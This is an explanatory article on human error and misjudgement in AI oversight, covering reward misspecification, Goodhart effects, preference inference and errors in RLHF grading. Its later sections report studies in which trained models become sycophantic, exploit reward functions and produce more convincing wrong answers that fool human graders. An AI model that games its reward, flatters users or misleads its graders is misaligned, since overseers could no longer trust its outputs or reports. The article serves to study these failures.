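# Human error and misjudgement as residual risks in the oversight of AI systems

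## What human oversight is, and what residual risk means

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to specify, check, correct or stop the system in order to reduce the risk of harm. An overseer is anyone who does part of that work, such as the engineer who writes down what the system should achieve, the contractor who scores its answers during training, the radiologist who corrects an AI-drafted report, or the operator with a stop button. All of them can make errors, and no amount of training and double-checking will eliminate every error. The harm that the remaining errors may cause is part of the system's residual risk, which is the risk that remains after people have taken protective measures.

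Researchers differ on what counts as human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to mitigate risk. This can happen at several levels, and includes a radiologist correcting one report in real time, a developer retraining the system after noticing accuracy drift over many cases, and a compliance officer enforcing regulations and contracts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. It excludes engineering decisions and performance monitoring. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, also places oversight mostly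 at run time, while the system is in use. A legal talk in the same report describes human involvement in design, inspection and run time.

A narrow definition of oversight makes it easier to say whose job it is, but it is too narrow for tracing errors. The person who approves an action at run time depends on an objective, a set of tests and a screen that other people chose months earlier. If those people chose badly, their mistakes affect the approver's decision.

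### Some terms from AI

Many current AI systems are built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Reinforcement learning trains such a model further. The model produces an answer or takes an action, the answer or action receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The reward is that score. It can come from a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests, from a person, or from a second model that has learned to predict people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such a second model. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call this method a default part of many training pipelines and point out that it assumes human raters can recognise good performance.

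A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer or action. Overseers can read it for signs that something is going wrong, but it may not be a full account of what produced the answer or action.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between steps. An agent's bad action can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it.

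### The overseer's five tasks

In the order of a system's life, overseers:

1. state objectives, which means deciding what the system should do, what it must leave alone, and which measurable goal will stand in for what people want;
2. grade outputs in training, so that the reward reflects somebody's view of good and bad work;
3. set up tests and monitoring, including the training data, the permissions the system holds and the events that raise an alarm;
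4. review outputs and actions, one by one or in samples, before or after they take effect;
5. correct or stop the system, by reversing an action, retraining the model or shutting it down.

This example and its figures are invented to make the later tasks concrete. A company runs an AI agent that changes live customer records by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and closing dormant accounts. Each month the agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm, for instance by deleting the history of a customer who is still active. One person approves or rejects every action before it takes effect.

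One proposal in 500 is harmful. A reviewer who works 21 eight-hour days a month has about a minute for each proposal and sees a harmful one roughly once a day.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and misjudgements

The usual vocabulary of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. The National Academies' *To Err Is Human* gives his definition of an error as a planned series of steps, in thought or action, that does not produce the intended result for reasons other than chance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan was any good.

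A slip occurs when someone intends the right action but performs the wrong one. Reason's medical example is a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. In the invented case, the reviewer decides to reject a deletion but clicks "approve" because she has clicked it 400 times that day. Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion and classifies about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips this way. In a 1982 example from Wales, a driver took a double-decker bus under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died.

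A lapse is an error in which someone forgets a step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seems to have had one while preparing Claude 4. Its testers found that models would often comply with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes a passage from the company's system card in which Anthropic reports that it had mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset (a chosen set of examples for further training) that included such prompts. The company did not think the omission was the only cause.

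A mistake is an error in which someone carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. Reason distinguishes rule-based mistakes, where someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one, from knowledge-based mistakes, where the situation is new and no rule fits. The reviewer makes a rule-based mistake if she approves every merge of two records with the same name and birth date, and two different customers share both. Mistakes are the harder kind of error to detect. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason observes that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still argue about them after detection.

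Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats mistakes and errors of judgement as one category. For the oversight of AI, it helps to separate out misjudgements, which are wrong assessments that people make despite taking care, because the evidence was missing, misleading or too hard to evaluate. Suppose the reviewer thoroughly checks a proposed account closure and finds no activity for three years. The customer's recent orders are in another database that she cannot see, so more care would not have helped her.

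Each type of failure calls for a different remedy. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better task design can make them rarer. Training in good procedures is the main protection against mistakes. Neither training nor task design does much to prevent misjudgements unless it provides better evidence or an easier question. HSE also separates errors from violations, which are deliberate and usually well-meaning departures from procedure, such as approving a whole page of actions at once to clear a backlog. It warns that a failure may not fit one category. Anthropic's missing dataset, for example, could have resulted as easily from a slip in a configuration file as from a forgotten step.

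### Errors that cancel out and errors that lie in wait

Some errors shrink when several people do the same job. If two graders score an answer 6 and 7, and might well swap scores next week, the difference is random error, which averaging over many graders largely removes. Averaging does not remove a systematic bias, such as nearly all graders adding a point for a confident tone, however many graders there are. Reinforcement learning on those scores would then push the model towards sounding confident.

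Reason insists that errors are not random, meaning that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. British studies of trains passing signals at danger found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of cases, which suggests that poorly placed or hard-to-see signals were more to blame than careless drivers. A manager who finds that a reviewer has approved harmful actions should therefore check whether the errors cluster around particular screens or hours before looking for a new reviewer.

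Errors also differ in when they take effect. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separates active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, which designers, managers and writers of procedures create and which may lie dormant for years. In the invented case, approving a harmful deletion is an active failure, and it takes effect at once. A latent condition would be an approval screen designed to list only the first ten records an action will affect. The screen might do no damage for months, since most actions affect fewer than ten. Then the agent proposes a merge that affects 300 records, and the reviewer approves it after seeing only ten of them.

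Reason calls these "latent conditions" because the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. A limit of ten may have been sensible at the time. He says latent conditions can provoke errors on the spot, as a one-minute allowance per action would, and can leave long-lasting holes in the defences, as the shortened list does. People can find and repair latent conditions before harm occurs, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

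### Hazard, risk and residual risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability takes into account the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once things have started to go wrong. The agent's power to delete records is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often the agent proposes a bad deletion, whether anyone can undo it in time, and how serious the loss is for the customer.

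Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures have been taken. According to ISO/IEC, every product or system has some, so it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, given the current values of society. It says designers should first remove or reduce the hazard itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Taking away the agent's permission to delete records comes first in this order because it removes the hazard, which remains if a person is asked to approve each deletion.

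### Defence in depth

When one safeguard is not enough, engineers add others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* describes this approach as using multiple independent and redundant layers to compensate for human and mechanical failures, so that safety never depends on a single layer. Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, shut and move. An accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices line up.

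How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that all of them fail together is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, that chance is 10 per cent, ten times the failure rate of the single safeguard.

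Real arrangements lie somewhere between these extremes. They move towards the worse one when checks are dependent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software. Normally a reviewer may catch what a developer overlooked, and a tester may catch what both missed. If AI systems with the same blind spots do all three jobs, a flaw in those blind spots gets into the code, passes review and is never tested for. Human checks can be dependent in the same way, as when a second reviewer looks at the same ten-record screen as the first and so is missing the same information.

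### Oversight as one more fallible layer

Human oversight is often one of the later safeguards, meant to deal with the risks that the others leave. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, directs it in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues report that people increasingly regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it cannot address all risks.

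But an overseer is also a protective measure; ISO/IEC includes supervision among its examples. A designer therefore has to work out the residual risk twice, before and after adding the overseer. In the invented case, 20 harmful actions a month reach the reviewer. If her miss rate, the share of harmful actions she lets through, is 10 per cent, two take effect each month; at 50 per cent, ten do. Even a 10 per cent miss rate may understate the remaining risk, since the two actions she misses could be the most damaging.

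The overseer can also add harm by making a false stop, which means blocking or reversing something good. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, sometimes override accurate outputs. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 9,980 harmless proposals, she blocks about 100 good actions a month, five times the number of harmful proposals.

Oversight can fail even when the overseer is careful. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if she has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job. Even a conscientious reviewer lacks the knowledge if she has one minute per action and a truncated list of records, and someone whose stop button doesn't work lacks the power. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed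 oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to prevent it.

The evidence on how well people oversee AI systems in practice is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, but also evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions with too little checking. They also report critics' point that companies often introduce an AI system because they expect it to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to supervise it. We can't infer how often errors will be missed just from knowing that there is a reviewer, and HSE lists as a common pitfall the assumption that an operator will always be present, detect the problem and act at once.

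Someone designing or judging an oversight arrangement can start by writing down, for each of the five tasks, what an overseer could get wrong and how that would show. They can then estimate how often each error will happen. HSE cautions against precise probabilities, usually very low ones, that come without documented assumptions or data. The next step is what Reason calls error management, which means making dangerous errors rarer and, since that never fully works, building the system to tolerate errors and contain the damage. For the customer database, a screen that lists every affected record would make errors rarer, and a 30-day undo for deletions would contain the damage. The final step is to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it is not, under ISO/IEC's procedure the designer reduces the risk further and assesses it again.

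## Mistakes in stating what the system should do

An overseer must first state an objective, and the objective people write down rarely matches their intent exactly. The company with the customer database wants records that its staff can rely on. No program can directly compute how reliable the records are, so the company rewards the agent for something it can count, such as the number of duplicates it removes. A proxy objective is a measurable goal like this one that stands in for what people want. In reinforcement learning, it is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action.

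People can misstate what a system should do by leaving something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind and never thinks of lava, so nothing in the robot's reward function reliably penalises driving into it.

A measurable stand-in can also fail to match what people wanted it to measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a 2016 case in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. The designers had expected points and winning to go together.

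An objective may fit only the cases that the designer tried. A company might define a dormant account as one with no login for three years. That definition might be right for every shopper in a test sample but wrong for a school that orders by post.

In Reason's terms, these are mostly mistakes rather than slips, because the designer writes exactly what she meant to write. They are also latent conditions, because the missing penalty for lava does no harm until the system runs in an environment with lava.

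### How often experts write a faulty objective

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small simulated task. Sixteen of them wrote one that failed to encode the task.

The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, it can eat only if it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and one reward each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They had an hour, and earned a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten.

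Participants could have stated the task correctly by entering 1 for "not hungry" and 0 otherwise, and any of the algorithms on offer could have learned from that. Instead, 97 per cent of them added rewards or penalties for intermediate states, a common way to speed up learning.

Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant ranked the situations sensibly, giving −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. But on the smaller of the study's two grids, opposite corners can be nine steps apart, and an agent that leaves the water has a 61 per cent chance of getting thirsty on the way to the food. So it collects more reward by staying at the water, hungry, for 0.5 a step.

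Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was. A reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total of these numbers over the whole run, so a moderately good situation that the agent can prolong may add more to that total than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent of participants remarked on this.

Booth and colleagues also looked for reward functions that participants had fitted too closely to one algorithm. They examined 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen had rejected an earlier function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. In one case, an algorithm kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps with the rejected function, and for about 1,000 with the submitted one.

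This was one toy problem, and most of the participants were students, so 53 per cent is not a reliable estimate for other projects. Professionals usually have more than an hour, but their objectives are much harder to write and have no correct answer to compare them with. Trial and error also seems to be normal practice. Of the 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 per cent had used it for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight publications whose authors described their process.

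### Why optimisation magnifies a small error

An error that hardly matters on average can matter a great deal once a system searches for high scores. Suppose each candidate answer has a true value V, and the scorer records U = V + e, where e is an error. Let V and e be independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. The average error over all candidates is then zero. Among candidates with a high score it is not, because a high score is partly a sign of a lucky error. The expected true value of a candidate that scores u is

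E[V given U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e)).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from U, which is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because e is independent of V, the covariance is var(V) and the variance of U is var(V) + var(e).

If both variances equal 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score of about 4.6. The fraction is one half, so about 2.3 of that score is true value and the other 2.3 is error.

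The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows as the search covers more candidates. With ten candidates, the winner scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1. With a million, it scores 6.9 and has a true value of 3.4. Searching more candidates still helps in this model, since the true value keeps rising, but anyone who judges the system by its score will overestimate it by more and more. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

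### When the gain disappears altogether

The result depends on errors rarely being extreme. Suppose instead that a fault in the scoring program adds between 50 and 5,000 points to one candidate in 200, and that the other scores are accurate. Among 1,000 candidates, the chance that the fault raises at least one score is above 99 per cent. The candidate with the largest error will then almost certainly win, and its true value will be about zero, the same as a randomly picked candidate's.

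Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error in the score is independent of the true value V and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and V has much lighter tails, then the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, because nearly all extremely high scores come from extremely large errors.

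As a safeguard, developers who train a model on human feedback usually penalise it for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. Training maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can raise its reward with almost no penalty. It raises the probability of outputs that score above some huge number t to about c/t, which adds roughly c to its average reward, and otherwise behaves as before. As t grows, these outputs become rarer and the penalty shrinks towards zero. The reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they think ordinary training would more likely produce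 a different one.

Researchers scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open reward models and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The results were fairly reassuring because they were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. But the models were small, and no search could cover every possible text.

Light tails alone do not guarantee a gain from selection, because the positive result also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value, V, is normal with variance 1. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error, so selection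 again brings no gain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why earlier researchers saw true performance fall as optimisation continued.

Capping the reward prevents the extreme case but can introduce a new mistake. If a developer caps the profits and losses that count towards a trading system's reward, the system is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

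### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a system should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than take it literally, and should interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. They call the problem of inferring the intended objective from the written one "inverse reward design".

Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment she is designing for. The probability that she writes a given objective is proportional to exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces there). Here β represents how competent the system assumes the designer is, and is a different quantity from the β in the KL penalty. A β of zero means she writes objectives at random, and a high β means she almost never writes a poor one.

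In a small example with invented numbers, the engineer's test yard has two routes to the target, a path of four dirt steps and a shortcut of two grass steps. She writes an objective that gives each dirt step a penalty of 1 and each grass step a penalty of 3, but she forgets lava, which therefore has no penalty. The robot takes the dirt path. The example assumes, for simplicity, that she could have written only this objective or one that sends the robot over the grass. It also assumes that the robot initially treats three possible intentions as equally likely, all of which give dirt a penalty of 1.

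| Possible intention | True value of path | True value of shortcut | Probability after reading the objective (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 0 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Grass costs 3, lava costs 100 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 0 | −4 | −2 | 6% |

If she had either intention in which grass costs 3, the chance that she would write an objective leading to the path is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If she thought grass cost only 1, the chance is 0.12. Dividing each intention's chance by the sum of all three gives the last column. The written objective is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because the yard contained none. The robot therefore stays undecided between a lava cost of 0 and one of 100.

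The robot later comes to a strip of lava two steps wide, which it can avoid by taking six steps on dirt. A robot that takes the objective literally crosses the lava, because crossing carries a penalty of 0 and the detour a penalty of 6. A cautious robot takes the detour, because the worst plausible penalty is 6 for the detour and 200 for crossing. In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps, cautious robots avoided it far more reliably than literal ones. The cautious robots did worse when the designer had attached rewards to the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

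This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Uncertainty about the objective also affects whether a system will let people switch it off, which is covered in the later discussion of stopping.

The method depends on how well it models designers' errors. Suppose the engineer did not mind grass, and typed 3 when she meant 1. The robot would then assign a probability of 6 per cent to what she meant. If it assumed she was more competent, with β at 5, that probability would fall to about 1 in 44,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and does not allow for systematic bias.

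Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for inverse reward design, because many of their experts' functions worked in some layouts and failed in others. But five of the 30 functions failed even in the easy layouts, so the method's central assumption was false for those designers. The cause was often a shared habit of ranking situations, and treating the resulting errors as independent and random would lead to wrong inferences.

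### Inferring what people want from what they do

If people cannot write down what they want, a system might learn it by watching them. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. It has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, commonly "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

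Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the task is impossible without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

A reviewer who approves a page of deletions may want the records gone and be acting sensibly. She may also want to keep them and reliably act against that goal, or want nothing in particular and approve from habit. Each explanation can be extended to fit everything she does, so more observation cannot separate them, even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

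Armstrong and Mindermann find that when several accounts of what a person wants fit her behaviour, choosing the simplest does not help to identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (how she acts on it). Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. An account in which she wants nothing needs little more than a list of what she does. A realistic account has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a person's actual wants to their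 reverse.

They conclude that a system cannot learn from observation alone and also needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepts that the general problem of inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour is unsolvable. It notes, however, that a system can identify the function if the person is fully rational and the system can choose which tasks to set her. The rationality requirement can be partly relaxed. The paper adds that behaviour is often a clumsy way to communicate, since someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can simply say so.

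A model of human behaviour will always be somewhat wrong, so it also matters how far a small error in the model can distort what a system infers about a person's wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be large in the worst case. When actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the system to infer wants that are far from the real ones. The example used to prove this is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the system happens to observe.

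The positive result rules out such cases by requiring a person's behaviour to respond smoothly to what they want, a condition formally called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving that divergence halves the upper limit on the error.

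In their simulations, this held for people who overestimate their control over events, are short-sighted, or are still learning. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the researchers moved their model from ideal play towards how people actually played.

This addresses the worry about small errors, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Hong and colleagues assume that the right reward function is identifiable, and their model approaches real behaviour because they already have a record of it. They also found a simple navigation problem that does not meet the smoothness condition, and warn that someone who relies on the guarantee where it does not apply could get a disastrous inference without knowing it. Modest assumptions make much of the inference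 possible again if they are roughly true of the people concerned.

A wrong assumption about a person's bias can do more damage than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that knew which bias a simulated person had with systems that assumed noisy rationality by default. Assuming noisy rationality hurt the inference much more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off, and a system that assumes noisy rationality wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not worth much more to her.

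Recent research has moved towards people whose behaviour is harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning the task, as a newly hired reviewer would be, and proves guarantees in some settings and impossibility in others. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can instead be influenced to express preferences in the way a preference model assumes, which bears on errors in the comparisons people make when grading.

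### Catching a wrong objective

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define two separate rewards, one that states the real task and one that helps the algorithm learn. For the database agent, the real task might be that no active customer loses any history and that staff find one record per customer. The company can adjust the training reward as often as it likes, but should judge the result against the real task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also recommends writing out the whole specification, including when a run ends and how heavily later rewards count. Only one of the ten papers it focused on had described these details thoroughly.

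The designer can then compare the two definitions before any training. She describes a few complete runs, some good and some bad, ranks them by the intended outcome, and checks whether their total rewards give the same order. If the participant whose agent stayed at the water had done this for a long walk to the food, the totals would have been in the wrong order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for comparing a stakeholder's preferences with a reward function in this way. It cautions that the result may mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

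Tests on unseen cases should include some that look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that would expose a faulty reward function, and in simulations this worked better than picking environments at random or by difficulty. In one revealing case, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles.

Someone other than the designer should also look for exploits by asking how an agent could earn the highest score while doing the job as badly as possible. For example, an agent rewarded for each duplicate it removes could create duplicates and then remove them. The designer may miss this because she knows what the reward is meant to encourage. A reviewer who has not seen the designer's test cases is more useful, since she is less likely to overlook the same things.

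Once the system is running, the clearest sign of a wrong objective is a score that rises while a separate measure of the outcome stays flat or falls. If the number of duplicates removed rises by half and complaints about missing orders rise too, the company should suspect the objective before it blames the agent. It should also inspect by hand any handful of scores far above the rest, since heavy-tailed error can produce such outliers. An agent that spends unusually long on an intermediate step also warrants inspection, as does a reward function that needs a new penalty every few weeks. None of these signs is conclusive, because complaints may rise for other reasons and an exceptional score may be deserved, but the overseer can use them to decide which records to check first.

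## Mistakes in grading outputs used for training

For many tasks, people can recognise good work that they could not have defined in advance. Developers train models on these tasks by asking graders to judge the outputs and deriving the reward from their judgements. A grading error becomes an error in the training objective, and training can magnify it just as it magnifies a fault in a written reward function.

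### From comparisons to behaviour

Graders usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores each answer so that the gaps between scores predict the graders' choices. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. In words, the chance that a grader prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 0.41 gives 60 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If graders prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons, A will score about 0.41 more than B, whatever their reason for preferring it.

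Reinforcement learning then raises the model's average score, while the KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why trained models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong.

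Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its answers, and graders prefer agreement to correction in 60 per cent of comparisons. Suppose also that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to 27 per cent with β at 1, 65 per cent with β at 0.2, and 94 per cent with β at 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues show that when scores vary both among answers that agree with a false claim and among answers that correct it, light training increases sycophancy if the agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. A model that almost never agreed with false claims before training changes little, because there is hardly any agreement for training to amplify.

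*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparison data in which Sharma and colleagues found that graders were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

### Noise and bias

Random mistakes do less damage than a shared preference of this kind. Suppose graders would prefer answer A at a true rate p, but in a randomly chosen share h of comparisons they click the wrong button. The recorded rate is

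(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = (1 − 2h)p + h.

With p at 0.60 and h at 0.20, this is 0.56. Answer A is still ahead, so the developer can recover the right order with enough data, as is true for any h below one half. But the noise shrinks A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 6, so the developer needs nearly three times as many comparisons to detect it. The noise also shrinks the gap in scores from 0.41 to 0.24, so training favours the better answer less strongly.

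Now suppose graders can check 60 per cent of the questions and always choose the correct answer to those. For the other 40 per cent, which they cannot check, they choose a confident-sounding wrong answer. They are right 60 per cent of the time, which looks slightly better than the 56 per cent in the noisy case.

A model trained with noisy graders can still learn to give the better answer every time. If the graders are biased, however, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of question learns to reward correctness on one and confidence on the other. A model fully optimised against that reward model would be wrong on 40 per cent of questions, and the graders would approve all of its answers. Collecting more comparisons would only reinforce the reward model's error.

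Even simple slips can create a bias if they happen more often with one kind of answer. If graders miss errors mainly at the end of long answers, for example, training can push the model toward writing long answers.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two small language models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems.

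For the stories, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had the full passage and the model's argument, and three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The graders judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

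The researchers tried two reward models for questions about the stories. One imitated people's judgements of answers to these questions, and the other came from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests graders wrote for themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in graders' approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that graders accepted |
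|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column is the graders' miss rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Graders used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort does not explain the rise in the miss rate. The programs written after training were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test that a grader wrote. On the stories, the trained model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

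Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length during training. They estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story text, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

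Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only reason for the original result. They did not repeat the study with human graders. For the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, they checked the starting model's accuracy but did not repeat the reinforcement learning.

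Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They stand by their claim and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long article either. They add that many companies still have to shorten their inputs. Both sides agree that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

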